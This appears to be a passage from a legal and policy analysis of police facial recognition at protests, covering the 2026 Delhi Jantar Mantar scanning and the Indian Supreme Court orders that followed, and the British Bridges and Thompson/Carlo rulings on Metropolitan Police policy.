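American courts have mostly thrown out lawsuits that claim a chilling effect from state surveillance. Stevens and colleagues cite two Supreme Court cases. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the court treated the chill as "subjective", and in *Clapper v. Amnesty* (2013), it found the claimed harm "too speculative". To succeed, someone has to show both that she would have gone to a protest and that she stayed at home because of surveillance, and she is usually the only witness to either fact. Petitioners in Delhi who say that police scanning intimidated protesters face a similar difficulty.

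The difficulty also affects proportionality, because a judge has to weigh the benefit of scanning against the harm. The Metropolitan Police can tell a court that live scanning led to 962 arrests in a year, but nobody can count the marchers who stayed at home. Murray and colleagues argue that this favours the state, because security agencies can describe successful operations and judges often accept their claims about usefulness, while the harm is uncertain and so gets less weight. They add that the European Court of Human Rights often warns that secret surveillance could destroy democracy but pays little attention to its effects on society as a whole.

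A court could instead presume that scanning a protest deters some people and require the police to justify it. The police would then lose more often, and earlier, because they would have to explain why they needed scanning at a particular march before anyone had proved harm. The risk, as Solove described, is that a presumption may reward unfounded claims. A judge could reduce that risk by asking for research on comparable surveillance instead of one person's account, and by applying a weaker presumption where scanning is brief and the watchlist is short.

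Romero wants courts to move in this direction. In *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* (2026), she wrote that people had dismissed chilling effects as too subjective or too hard to prove, and that her study was meant to give national and regional courts a framework for dealing with them. She presented it to the UN Human Rights Council in June 2026. She also wants governments to take a precautionary approach and assess surveillance systems as a whole. Ghosh (2026) reports in *On the State's Radar* that she recommends weighing the harm of each new technology against its usefulness in the setting where a state plans to use it. Her study is a special rapporteur's report, so it does not bind any court.

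## What happened when Delhi Police scanned protesters, and what did the courts do?

Delhi Police bought facial recognition software in 2018 to trace missing children, after a Delhi High Court case about children the force had failed to find. Later that year, the force told the court that the software's accuracy was 2%. In August 2026, it told India's Supreme Court that facial recognition had picked out 2,873 people with criminal records at a student protest. At least 25 of those people appear to have been in jail at the time.

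### From missing children to marchers

Police were using the software at political events within two years. In December 2019 large crowds marched against the Citizenship (Amendment) Act, which eases the path to citizenship for non-Muslim migrants from three neighbouring countries. Police filmed the marches, and The Indian Express reported that month that officers had used such footage to build a set of photographs of "rabble-rousers and miscreants" and had screened people arriving at a rally by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. A court had been involved in the search for missing children, but the police alone decided whom to label a rabble-rouser.

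In February 2020, riots in north-east Delhi killed 53 people, most of them Muslims. Home Minister Amit Shah told Parliament the next month that facial recognition had identified more than 1,100 people, and that police had loaded the software with pictures from voter cards and driving licences. Like the British forces that searched passport photographs, Delhi Police used pictures that people had provided for another purpose. They used the software again after 26 January 2021, when some of the farmers protesting against new agricultural laws left an agreed route and entered Delhi's Red Fort.

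In July 2022 the force described a much narrower practice. In replies to requests under India's Right to Information Act, it said it generally restricted facial recognition to missing people, dead bodies and heinous crimes, and treated a similarity score of 80% or more as a positive match. A.A. Rahim, a member of Parliament, attached these replies to his Supreme Court challenge against the scanning of protesters, *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (2026).

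As with other similarity scores, this is not an 80% chance that the match is right. Rahim calls the figure arbitrary and scientifically unvalidated.

Delhi Police rely on an internal order of 9 June 2022 as their authority to use facial recognition. No Indian statute authorises or limits police use of the technology, according to Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, a briefing for civil service exam candidates. Police therefore decide for themselves what match threshold to use and how long to keep the data.

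### Years in jail before trial

The riots of 2020 led to the best documented prosecutions that relied on this software. One case concerns Head Constable Ratan Lal, who was shot during the violence and later died. The investigating officer, Inspector Gurmeet Singh, said that his team had "solved" the case with AI Vision, a facial recognition program from the Indian company Innefu Labs, and Amped FIVE, which enhances images and video. He confirmed that police had identified all the accused with these tools, according to The Wire's investigation *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?*, which the Pulitzer Center also published.

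Of the 29 accused, 27 have since won bail and a court has discharged one. Many spent years in jail with no trial in sight, and The Wire found that they had lost relatives and livelihoods and fallen into debt. Bail is not an acquittal, and Indian judges sometimes grant it because a trial has stalled, so we cannot tell from these figures how many of the 29 identifications were wrong. But judges seem to have been much less willing than the police to keep people locked up on this evidence. The prosecutor, Amit Prasad, had told the Delhi High Court that the use of the Amped software was enough to establish identity, The Wire reported. However, the software sharpens images, and someone must still decide whose face they show.

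Police went further after riots in the Jahangirpuri area of Delhi in April 2022. Jignasa Sinha reported in the Indian Express that they had charged 37 people and taken more than 25 of them to a forensic laboratory. There they photographed the accused in the same poses as the figures in the CCTV footage, used the software to compare each pair of images, and planned to present the results in court.

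Matching the pose removes one source of error, but it does not provide an independent check if facial recognition first identified the suspect. A man who looks enough like the rioter to be wrongly matched once will probably be wrongly matched again.

The best known challenge outside Delhi comes from S.Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, in the southern state of Telangana. Police there stopped him in 2021, made him take off his Covid mask and photographed him. He asked the Telangana High Court to declare the state's use of facial recognition unconstitutional. In January 2022 the court asked the state to respond, but more than three years later it had still not ruled.

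### The scanning at Jantar Mantar

In June 2026 a youth movement called the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP) began a sit-in and hunger strike at Jantar Mantar, a common protest site in New Delhi. The protest was over NEET-UG, the national entrance test for medical courses, which the government had cancelled after question papers leaked. Some students had died by suicide. The CJP wanted the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, to resign. Rahim says that the police had given permission and that the crowd peaked at more than 10,000.

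On 20 July the protesters tried to march to Parliament. When they pushed against the barricades, police used tear gas and wooden batons, according to Chaturvedi's *Supreme Court clarifies student protest order exposing flawed policing of dissent*. Human Rights Watch's *India excessive force used against student protesters* (2026), based on ten verified videos and interviews with nine witnesses, also describes internet shutdowns. The government denied any excesses. It said hardened criminals had infiltrated the protest and more than 280 officers had suffered serious injuries.

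Police said they were scanning faces because of the supposed infiltrators. By 24 July they had placed four facial recognition units at the main entry and exit points, linked directly to the force's database (The Pioneer, *Delhi Police deploy facial recognition system at Jantar Mantar*, 2026). Officers watched the results in real time. The system was meant to look for wanted criminals, absconders, "history-sheeters" and "bad characters". The last two are Indian police terms for people a force has on file as habitual offenders. Police sources said that the system did not use Aadhaar, the national identity database, and that similar units had operated at earlier large gatherings (Mehrotra, *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site*, 2026).

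Rahim lists far more equipment. The Ikshana, a surveillance vehicle from the company CP Plus, processed camera feeds live. Some officers wore AjnaLens smart glasses, which can also recognise faces, and he attached purchase records for them. Drones, towers and body-worn cameras supplied more pictures, and officers filmed protesters on their own phones. Police also took fingerprints at random and checked them against a national database with an app called Abhigyan, without arresting anyone. He says there were no signs about any of this, and that some officers threatened to send young protesters' pictures to their parents and colleges.

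These are allegations from one side of a lawsuit, but the police themselves told reporters about the four units. Kava and Karunakaran report in *Delhi Police’s AI surveillance network and why it’s under scrutiny* that Meta smart glasses are also in use at protests.

Police also went through CCTV footage from 20 to 22 July, which showed people breaching barricades, attacking police and damaging vehicles, according to NDTV's *Face Scan Done, Cops Now Zero In On Delhi Protesters*. The number of people flagged therefore probably includes both live alerts at the gates and later matches from video.

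### Who the 2,873 are

By 28 July that number had reached 2,873. Officials said 989 of them had serious criminal records, according to Hindustan Times' *Murder, rape, narcotics* (2026). In the list they gave the Supreme Court, police put the other 1,884, almost two thirds, in a residual category of other offences, Civilsdaily reports. Police also told the court that their system holds only people accused of serious offences and leaves out petty matters such as traffic fines. Both statements can be true only if police count many offences besides murder, rape, kidnapping and robbery as serious.

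Police did not specify whether the people flagged were convicts, accused people awaiting trial or merely people named in a case. Police in India, as elsewhere, open criminal cases over protests, so a veteran activist with several such cases against her could be flagged as having a criminal record even if no court had convicted her. But Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* reports an affidavit in which police said that 92 of the 2,873 people flagged were linked to more than ten cases each.

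Police published no total of faces scanned, so nobody can work out the false positive identification rate. The 2,873 people with criminal records would be 29% of a crowd of 10,000, the reported peak, which is a remarkably high share. Over a week many more than 10,000 people may have passed the cameras, which would make the share smaller but the number of false matches larger. In the British test of Cognitec's software at a threshold of 0.8, 2.7% of scans of people in no police database returned a match. At that rate, about 106,000 such scans would produce 2,873 matches even if nobody in the crowd had a criminal record. Delhi's software could be much better or worse than that, and nothing suggests that all the matches were false, but nobody can rule it out without the total.

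### The 25 people who were already in jail

In early September a newspaper checked 205 of the people flagged against police, jail and court records. At least 25 had been in the Tihar, Mandoli or Rohini prison complexes on the dates when the system placed them at the protest. *Delhi Police Facial Recognition Flaw*, a report in Marathi by Sankpal, links the investigation to the Indian Express, and Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) carried its main finding. The breakdown below uses Civilsdaily's figures, and the row for rape includes cases under the Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act.

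| Accusation | Flagged people checked | In jail when flagged | Share in jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 101 | 17 | 17% |
| Attempt to murder | 37 | 4 | 11% |
| Rape | 67 | 4 | 6% |
| All | 205 | 25 | 12% |

For this sample, 25 is a minimum. Jail records can prove that someone was elsewhere, but a man on bail whom the software wrongly placed at Jantar Mantar while he sat at home in another district has no such record. Suppose that *e* is the share of the 205 matches that named the wrong person, and *j* is the share of those wrongly named people who happened to be in jail. The check could only detect the product of the two, so

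*e* × *j* = 25/205, or about 12%.

If half of the wrongly named people were in jail, about 24% of the matches were wrong, and if a quarter were, about 49% were wrong. The figure falls to 12% only if all of them were in jail. The highest share in the table is for people accused of murder, which fits this reasoning because they are the most likely to be in custody.

The result cannot be extended to all 2,873, because the reporters checked people facing the most serious accusations, not a random sample. People accused of lesser offences are much less often in jail, so the same check would find fewer errors among them even if the software made just as many. Their photographs may also be older or worse. Applying 12% to the full list would give about 350 wrong matches, but the true number could be well above or below that.

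Civilsdaily describes the match dates as the days on which the system placed people at the site. But 21 of the 25 matches are dated 25 July, which might mean that police ran one batch of searches that day and logged the search date. If the recording was from 20 July, a man arrested in between could have been at the protest and then in jail. That would require an arrest within those few days, though, and people accused of murder often spend months or years in custody before trial.

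A wrong match of this sort affects both the prisoner, who was in custody at the time, and the stranger at the protest whose face produced the match and who may not know it. According to Civilsdaily, police do not tell people when the system has flagged them, so mistakes come out only when a journalist or a court looks.

### The first Supreme Court orders

The Supreme Court first refused to hear a plea about police abuses against the students, saying "don't waste our time", Human Rights Watch reported. On 24 July it agreed to hear such a plea. The next day Pradhan resigned, and two ministers promised protest leaders that the government would withdraw the cases against students.

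On 28 July the Supreme Court of India found that the allegations made a compelling case for an independent investigation. Its interim order in *Shailendra Mani Tripathi versus Union of India & Ors* (2026) told the authorities to preserve all CCTV, drone and body-camera footage, keep protesters' personal data out of the public domain, and take no coercive measures against the protesting students. Police could continue to investigate, but the states had to release detained children who had no criminal record.

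The judges did not mention facial recognition. They ordered the authorities to preserve the footage, which the petitioners needed as evidence of police violence, but this also kept the faces in it available for searching. They excluded "persons with criminal antecedents" from the protection against coercive measures. Police were using facial recognition to decide who those people were, so a student who was falsely matched could lose the court's protection.

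Police soon began using the exception to deny protection to students who had real police records but were accused of minor offences, Chaturvedi writes. On 3 August the court clarified that the exception applied only to people facing heinous charges. This restored protection to students with minor cases but still left out anyone the software mistook for a murder suspect.

### Does a face in a crowd need a law?

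Rahim filed his petition on the day of the first order. He relied mainly on *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), in which nine Supreme Court judges held that privacy is a fundamental right under Article 21 of the constitution, which protects life and personal liberty. The state may intrude on privacy only if a valid law authorises the intrusion, the aim is legitimate, and the measure is proportionate. Proportionality includes showing that the measure is necessary and that no less restrictive one would achieve the aim.

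On the first requirement, Rahim argues that no statute allows police to collect biometric data from people at a lawful assembly, and that an internal police order does not count as a law under *Puttaswamy*. The nearest statute, the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act of 2022, lets police take measurements from people who have been arrested or convicted, or who are in a few similar situations, but it does not mention crowds.

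Police answer that official databases hold the biometrics of people with criminal records in compliance with the law. Both sides may be right, because facial recognition compares two pictures, one from the database and one from a camera. The statute may well cover the database picture, but police do not say in their reply what law covers the camera picture.

The police have a stronger case on the second requirement. People had attacked officers, and preventing more violence is a legitimate aim. In an affidavit submitted in time for a hearing on 18 August, the police called facial recognition a legitimate and proportionate way to maintain order. They denied monitoring everyone, saying the system does not "capture, create, generate or maintain profiles" of every person present and collects personal information only on people with a criminal record. Jain (2026) repeats this last claim in the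 headline *Facial Recognition Tool Only Captures Persons Having Criminal Records At Protests*.

That cannot accurately describe live scanning, which computes a template for everyone who walks past. If police delete the templates that match nobody, the intrusion is briefer and milder. Rahim says they have disclosed no rule about this, and he cites a press report in which a senior officer said the force was following no data-retention guidelines at the protest and footage might stay on its systems indefinitely.

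Whether the scanning was necessary depends on the alternatives, and Rahim lists barricades, checks at the entrances, the riot police who were already present and ordinary video. An officer could fairly reply that none of these would single out a known violent offender who walked in calmly on a quiet day. But two thirds of the people on the police's own list had no named serious offence against them, which weakens that reply. It would be easier to justify a search for the face of one person seen on video throwing a stone, because the police would know of a specific offence before they tried to identify anyone.

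Rahim asked the court to halt all facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law or, failing that, to require an impact assessment before each use. He also wanted police to disclose their databases and threshold, delete the protesters' data, and let anyone who was there find out whether the system had flagged them and with what score. Separately, a public interest petition in the Delhi High Court alleged unlawful surveillance at the site. Police denied any illegal snooping and said they recorded only to keep order, according to Mehrotra.

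### The September settlement

The government had promised to drop the cases but said it could not simply do so. Once police register an FIR, they can close it only with a report that a magistrate may reject. On 18 August the judges indicated they were willing to use Article 142 of the constitution, which lets the Supreme Court make any order needed for complete justice in a case before it.

Jain (2026), in *Supreme Court Quashes FIRs Across Country Over Student Protests; Bars Future FIRs*, reports that on 1 September the Supreme Court quashed the cases that Delhi Police and four states had listed, ordered every other state to treat its own as closed, and barred new ones over the protests of 20 to 25 July. Justice Joymalya Bagchi explained that an FIR is "completely erased" once the court quashes it.

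The exception was for the 2,873, against whom the court let Delhi Police register a single new FIR, as the force had requested. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, for the government, said the FIR would concern only bodily harm and destruction of property, not attendance at the protest. He had told the judges in August that the 2,873 faced grave cases such as murder, rape and abduction, although officials had counted only 989 people with serious records. In an affidavit narrower than his request, the police said a special investigation team would examine only those with serious past offences, according to Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’*.

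Lawyers for the protesters objected. N. Hariharan asked for the list, arguing that no one could tell from a number alone who was listed or what they had allegedly done, and Chief Justice Surya Kant told the government to file it. Vrinda Grover said police had at most preliminary evidence that these people were present, and none that they had committed an offence. The Chief Justice accepted part of this, saying "We don't say they are offenders," according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC quashes Jantar Mantar protest FIRs across India*.

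Delhi Police say they don't act on a match until officers have verified in the field that the person was really there. That is a sensible rule, and it should protect the 25 prisoners if officers follow it. But the police had set no standard or deadline for that check, according to Civilsdaily, and it was still pending for the people on the list. Looking up whether a suspect is in a Delhi jail must be one of the easiest checks Delhi Police can make, yet the 25 were still on the list when the court gave its permission, more than five weeks after the protest.

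Mehta said on 1 September that police had not yet registered the new FIR. Neither account of the hearing mentions a deadline for registering it, so the people on the list could face the prospect of an FIR for a long time.

The order benefited everyone else. It ended prosecutions across the country, so it met the test that a safeguard must change the outcome of an actual case. But it came from a political bargain. The government applied to have the cases quashed because its ministers had promised this to the CJP on 25 July. In return, the CJP called off a march planned for 5 September, which the court had earlier refused to stop. The judges based their order on the "peculiar facts and circumstances of the case" and declared that it would not be a binding precedent, so a group with fewer supporters or a less popular cause could not rely on it. They also did not decide whether the scanning had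 been lawful. They let the police keep the matches and used them to identify who would not benefit from the settlement.

### New protests, and a question about privacy

The next large demonstration was planned for 10 October, within six weeks, when protesters intended to gather in New Delhi to demand the resignation of the Chief Election Commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar. Police detained more than 5,000 people beforehand, and the authorities closed train stations. Amber Sinha (2026) reports in *Guilty Until Proven Peaceful Under India’s Preemptive Policing Crackdown* that officers picked up the main organisers at home, at transport hubs and at airports, and attributes the operation to large-scale automated surveillance.

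Facial recognition may not have played much part in these detentions, because police can find a well-known organiser at home without it. The detentions matter here mainly because the September order, which covered only the July protests, did nothing to prevent them. *In Modi’s India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes surveillance technology and AI as part of a wider government effort to suppress student protest.

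On 3 November the Supreme Court issued notice on another petition, against facial surveillance at designated protest sites. Justice Bagchi asked what a "reasonable expectation of privacy" means in a public place, according to Jain (2026), *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?*. If people have no such expectation at a protest site, scanning them does not intrude on their privacy and police need not pass the *Puttaswamy* test, so the answer could settle the case early.

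In his petition, Rahim replies that privacy covers biometric data taken from a face anyone can see, because an earlier Supreme Court ruling held that privacy belongs to the person. A bystander at Jantar Mantar can look at a marcher and remember her, but the software gives an officer her name and police record, which the bystander could not learn by looking.

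## What have British courts required of police?

British judges accept that a force's own policy can count as part of the law if the force publishes it and it limits officers' discretion. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had fallen short of that standard, including when it scanned people outside an arms fair. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), High Court judges Holgate and Farbey found that the Metropolitan Police had met it. The British standard gives police more room than A.A. Rahim's argument in India that an internal police order is not a law and so cannot authorise police to scan a crowd.

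### Three rights and a rule about law

The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life (Article 8), freedom of expression (Article 10) and peaceful assembly (Article 11). People can enforce these rights in British courts through the Human Rights Act 1998. The state may restrict these rights only if the restriction passes two tests. It must be "in accordance with the law", or "prescribed by law" in Articles 10 and 11, and "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim such as preventing crime. Judges decide whether a restriction is necessary by asking whether it is proportionate.

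The legality test requires police to have some legal basis for what they do, and the rules must be public and clear enough for people to foresee how police will use them. Lord Sumption wrote in a 2019 Supreme Court case that the reach of a power must depend on the law and not on "the will of those who apply it". A rule that let officers scan any crowd they liked would fail, even if they used it sensibly. The rules need not be in a statute or settle every case in advance, but the more intrusive the method, the more precise they must be.

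A practice can pass the legality test and still be disproportionate. The Court of Appeal recounts the case of Catt, a peace campaigner who had been going to demonstrations since 1948. Police kept notes about him on an "extremism database", and most of them recorded little more than his presence at a protest. Police had arrested him twice, but he had no convictions. The UK Supreme Court ruled against him in 2015, but in 2019 the European Court of Human Rights found that the police had interfered disproportionately with his private life. It did not decide whether the rules had been clear enough. His is the only British case here in which a protester won on proportionality, and it involved written records, not facial recognition.

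### Scanning outside an arms fair

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff civil liberties campaigner supported by the campaign group Liberty, sued South Wales Police over two deployments. On 21 December 2017 the force parked a marked van in Queen Street, a busy shopping area, and scanned faces from 8am to 4pm. Its watchlists held 382 people wanted on warrants, one person suspected of a serious crime, and 536 other suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of any crime in its area. The system raised ten alerts, two of them wrong, and police arrested two people. Bridges said he was within two or three metres of the van before he knew about the scanning.

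On 27 March 2018 the force pointed its cameras at the entrance to Cardiff's Motorpoint Arena, which was hosting a defence industry exhibition. In earlier years protesters had damaged property there and made two hoax bomb calls. The watchlists held 347 people wanted on warrants, 161 suspects, and six people police had arrested at the event the year before, five of whom had convictions. Bridges was protesting outside, 25 to 30 metres from the van, and said he saw no officers giving out information about the cameras.

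The system raised one alert, which correctly identified a woman who had made a false bomb report at the previous year's event and received a suspended prison sentence. Officers told the event's commander and did nothing more. Police had good reason to want to know she was there. But they had also listed someone who had no conviction, because of an arrest at a protest a year earlier.

Nobody could check whether the cameras had captured Bridges's face, because the system immediately deletes faces it does not match. The force accepted his word that they had. If it had insisted on proof, passers-by would have found it very hard to sue, because the deletion that protects them also removes the evidence that they were scanned.

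### Why South Wales Police lost

The High Court dismissed Bridges's claim in 2019. The Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds, the most important being the legality test. The judges placed live scanning somewhere between taking a photograph in the street and keeping someone's fingerprints or DNA. Live scanning was new and automated, used sensitive data, and captured large numbers of people of no interest to the police, so the rules had to be tighter than those for ordinary cameras.

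The judges found that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist. One of its documents allowed watchlists to include people wanted for an offence or on a warrant, vulnerable people, and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges did not object to the other categories, but the last could cover anyone who interested the police, including the organiser of a peaceful march.

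The judges also found no rule about where cameras could go. The force cited a statement that it had used the system at events including large concerts, sports matches and indoor arenas. The judges said this described past use without limiting where officers could use the system next. As an example of a limit, they mentioned requiring police to have reasonable grounds to think people on the watchlist will be at the location. They called automatic deletion of unmatched faces crucial and said the rules must require it.

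The judges also found fault with the force's data protection assessment, in which police must set out the risks to people's rights and how they will reduce them. The force had written it on the assumption that scanning complied with Article 8. Because the scanning did not comply, the judges ruled that the assessment had failed to deal with the real risks.

The last successful ground was bias. Public bodies in Britain must consider how their decisions may affect people of different races and sexes, but South Wales Police had never tested whether the software made more mistakes with some groups than with others. The force relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, 208 of them false, which found that about 98% of the people flagged were white, whether the alert was right or wrong. The judges said this was no use without knowing the race of everyone who had walked past. The manufacturer would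 not release details of the photographs it had used to train the software. The judges thought that understandable, but said the force still had to find out for itself whether the software was biased. Having officers check each alert was not enough either, because people also make mistakes in recognising faces.

The judges did not find that the software was biased, and the duty does not require police to take any particular action if they learn that it is. But the ruling gave forces a strong reason to commission independent tests, such as the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 study.

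### The arguments Bridges lost

Bridges failed to show that the scanning was disproportionate. His lawyers argued that the court should weigh the effect on everyone who had passed the cameras. The force may have scanned around 500,000 faces in some 50 deployments. The judges answered that the effect on each person was negligible and that the question was not one of "simple multiplication", so adding more people did not make the effect weightier.

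That reasoning might not apply to a march, where it would make scanning 10,000 people hardly worse than scanning one. The judges noted that Bridges had complained only about the effect on himself, and accepted that someone who challenged a general policy might be able to rely on its effect on everybody. They were also weighing only privacy. If 500 people stay away from a march because of the cameras, the harm goes beyond 500 small losses of privacy, because the other marchers and the public lose something too.

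He also lost a technical argument about a policy document that the Data Protection Act 2018 requires, partly because both deployments took place before the Act came into force. By the time of the appeal, he accepted that police have the power to use live facial recognition, so the judges could rule only on how the force controlled its use.

Bridges originally claimed that the scanning also breached his rights to expression and assembly, but he did not pursue that claim. His lawyers complained that the data protection assessment ignored those rights, but the judges said the point fell outside the grounds of appeal. So the leading British case on police facial recognition does not decide whether police may use it at demonstrations, although part of the case arose at one.

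The judges declared that the force had acted unlawfully, the only remedy the two sides considered necessary. They did not order it to stop using the technology. Tomlinson (2020) called the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology, while Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) described a narrow victory. The judges declined to write new rules but suggested that it would be prudent for forces to have consistent ones. In 2022 the College of Policing published national guidance on live scanning. Officers must have regard to it but can depart from it with justification, and each force still writes its own policy.

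### Thompson's stop and the new London policy

Shaun Thompson, the man in the brief London stop mentioned earlier, is a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of crime. On 23 February 2024, police cameras near London Bridge matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist for breaching bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted that they had the right man but still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after he showed them a picture of his passport on his phone.

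Thompson went to court in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. They argued that the Met's policy had the same faults as the one in *Bridges*. Within two weeks the Met asked to pause the case while it finished a policy review it had decided on in March, about three weeks after Thompson's stop. It conceded that parts of the policy were unclear and might make it look more permissive than intended. On 11 September 2024 it replaced the policy. It then settled the original claim by paying Thompson, so no judge ruled on the policy under which officers had stopped him. He and Carlo amended their claim to challenge the new policy.

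According to the judges, the Met also raised its match threshold that summer, from 0.6 to 0.62 and then, on 25 July, to 0.64. This conflicts with POST's figure of 0.6 for the year to September 2025. The force had one false alert for every 33,435 faces from January to early September 2024, when the threshold was mostly 0.6, and about one for every 300,000 over the following year. If the judges are right, the stricter setting explains more of the low number of false alerts in that later year than POST's figure would suggest.

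### Where the cameras can go and whom they can look for

Under the September 2024 policy, the Met can scan for only three reasons. Each has its own rules on location and watchlists, which the table summarises. The force can also scan for missing people in places where it expects to find them.

| Reason for scanning | Where cameras can go | Main groups allowed on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Crime hotspot | In the hotspot, or on access routes within about 300 metres | Suspects in the kinds of crime common there; suspects in any serious crime; people wanted by the courts; people under certain court orders |
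| Security for infrastructure or a public event | Within about 300 metres of the site, or near its closest transport links | People convicted of or cautioned for terrorism, explosives or national security offences; suspects in serious crime or in offences that threaten public safety; people wanted by the courts; people under certain court orders |
| Specific intelligence about a person | Where the intelligence suggests that person will be | Suspects in serious crime; people wanted by the courts; missing or vulnerable people; some victims of serious crime |

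A hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where crime, or the rate at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for that police district. The Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres from corner to corner and scores each by the number of crimes over three years, how harmful they were and how often they happened. To use facial recognition at a public event, the force needs intelligence of a likely threat to public safety. It used this rule for the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, and a political march could qualify in the same way.

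These lists have no category like the "other persons" one that led the court to rule the South Wales policy unlawful, so police could not use them to put the 200 law-abiding marchers from the earlier example on a watchlist. The list of hotspot offences includes theft, violence, drugs, criminal damage and immigration offences, but has no heading for public order offences.

Police could still put some protesters on a watchlist. At an event, officers can list someone they reasonably suspect is about to commit an offence that threatens public safety, which requires them to predict what that person will do. They can also list anyone with a conviction or caution under the Terrorism Act 2000. That act covers bomb plots, but it also makes it a crime to express support for a banned organisation, for example on a placard.

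### The policy on protests

The Met's policy does not ban live scanning at demonstrations, but a senior officer must decide before any deployment whether it is proportionate. That officer should consider the risk that scanning will discourage people from joining a lawful assembly, both when police scan a protest and when a march is due to pass through a hotspot they are already scanning. In the policy, the force acknowledges that using the technology at a protest "may deter individuals" from exercising their rights.

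The officer then has to decide whether the scan is likely to achieve its purpose, whether police could achieve the same thing less intrusively (in which case the officer should refuse permission), and whether the benefit outweighs the interference with people's rights. In weighing the benefit, the officer can consider that scanning may reassure people that they can protest safely. The policy also states that the more people a scan affects, the less likely it is to be proportionate. On this point the Met's standard is stricter than the Court of Appeal's in *Bridges*, where the court declined to multiply the interference by the number of people affected.

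The policy also lets police skip the usual advance notice of a scan if it would compromise their intelligence or the operation.

### Why the judges accepted the policy

Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They treated the legality test as a protection against arbitrary decisions, meaning those based on an official's whim or malice. On that view, a very broad power can be lawful if some rule controls how officials use it. They contrasted the Met's policy with a counter-terrorism law that the European Court of Human Rights had rejected in 2010, after police stopped and searched two people near a London arms fair. That law had let officers act on no more than a hunch. Under the Met's policy, officers must fit each scan into a permitted category, apply in writing, and get approval from an officer who has considered proportionality.

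The claimants focused on the hotspots. Their expert, Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, estimated that hotspots and the zones around them covered 85% of London, or 62% when he counted only roads and paths. The Met said 25% of London lay in hotspots, but that it could place cameras in only 7.6%, since the rest was private property, river or otherwise unsuitable. The estimates can differ this much partly because an area can qualify on either its crime rate or how fast crime is rising, so two different quarters of London could count.

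The judges refused to admit Utley's reports. They saw "no inherent link" between how much of a city a policy covers and whether it is lawful, because a rule can cover a large area and still be clear. That is logically right, but a clear rule that covers most of the places a Londoner might go does little to help her know whether police might scan her on the way to a rally.

The judges also accepted that some people on a watchlist had no connection with the place where police were scanning, since police can add people wanted by the courts or suspected of serious crime to any hotspot list. In 130 deployments up to May 2025, the average watchlist had 15,537 names and the system found an average of 0.06% of them, or roughly nine people per deployment, according to data from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body that took part in the case. The claimants argued that the Met had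 reused identical lists in different places in the hope that somebody would walk past. The judges thought it might have done so but said this concerned how police applied the policy, not whether the policy was clear enough.

The judges reasoned that once police are scanning for some people, adding more names to the list does not intrude any further on innocent passers-by. That seems to be a mistake, because each extra face is another chance to match a stranger. The judges had themselves quoted National Physical Laboratory estimates in which false alerts rise with the length of the list, and more false alerts lead to more stops like Thompson's.

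### The questions the claimants left out

Thompson and Carlo argued only that the policy was not clear enough to count as law. They accepted that police may use live facial recognition, and did not claim that the Met's use of it was unnecessary or disproportionate. Nor did they allege a breach of the equality duty or criticise the policy's guidance on proportionality, which includes the passages on protest. The judges said the argument about racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted". They also thought it significant that the claimants had not named any missing safeguard. Bridges's lawyers had named several, such as a rule that only serious criminals could go on a watchlist, but neither court in that case had thought them necessary.

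The ruling that the policy complied with Articles 10 and 11 therefore settles little about protest. Both sides agreed that "prescribed by law" raised the same question as "in accordance with the law", so the judges answered it once for all three rights. They did not consider whether scanning a particular march would be justified. The equality commission argued that police should need a stronger justification for scanning protests than for other uses. The judges said its concerns might be important but were not what they had to decide.

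Carlo's own evidence did not help her challenge either. She had planned to attend a republican demonstration at the King's coronation but decided against it after the Met announced that it would use live facial recognition there. Researchers on chilling effects find this kind of evidence hard to obtain, and the Met did not dispute her right to sue. But her decision could not show whether the policy was clear. The judges also refused to admit a later statement, in which she said that an officer had called covering one's face "suspicious activity" when she asked why he had tried to stop someone.

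William Page of Birmingham Law School, writing on the legal blog Inforrm, called the case surprisingly narrow and the failure to press the discrimination argument a missed opportunity. But the claimants had reason to focus on legality. That argument had succeeded in *Bridges*, and a win on it would have undermined the whole policy, whereas a ruling on proportionality might have affected only one deployment.

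### The appeal, and the cameras the judges did not consider

Carlo said both claimants planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. Nine days after the judgment, Big Brother Watch asked supporters to help pay for the appeal in *Facial recognition fight is NOT over* (2026). It is unclear whether the Court of Appeal has agreed to hear the case. The High Court's ruling stands unless a higher court overturns it.

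Sir Mark Rowley denied that the Met had expanded its use of the cameras too quickly, Clarke reported for LBC. The following month, the force announced live scanning as part of a protest operation. It plans to mount cameras on lampposts and similar structures in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Large marches often pass through the West End. The judges had refused to consider the possible consequences of permanent cameras because they said doing so would be speculation.

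Neither ruling covers retrospective searches of footage from a march, or officers photographing someone and searching for a match on the spot. Big Brother Watch (2026) said that in November 2026 the Met gave 100 officers, as part of its trial, a tool for these on-the-spot searches.

### How much protection is a policy that police can rewrite?

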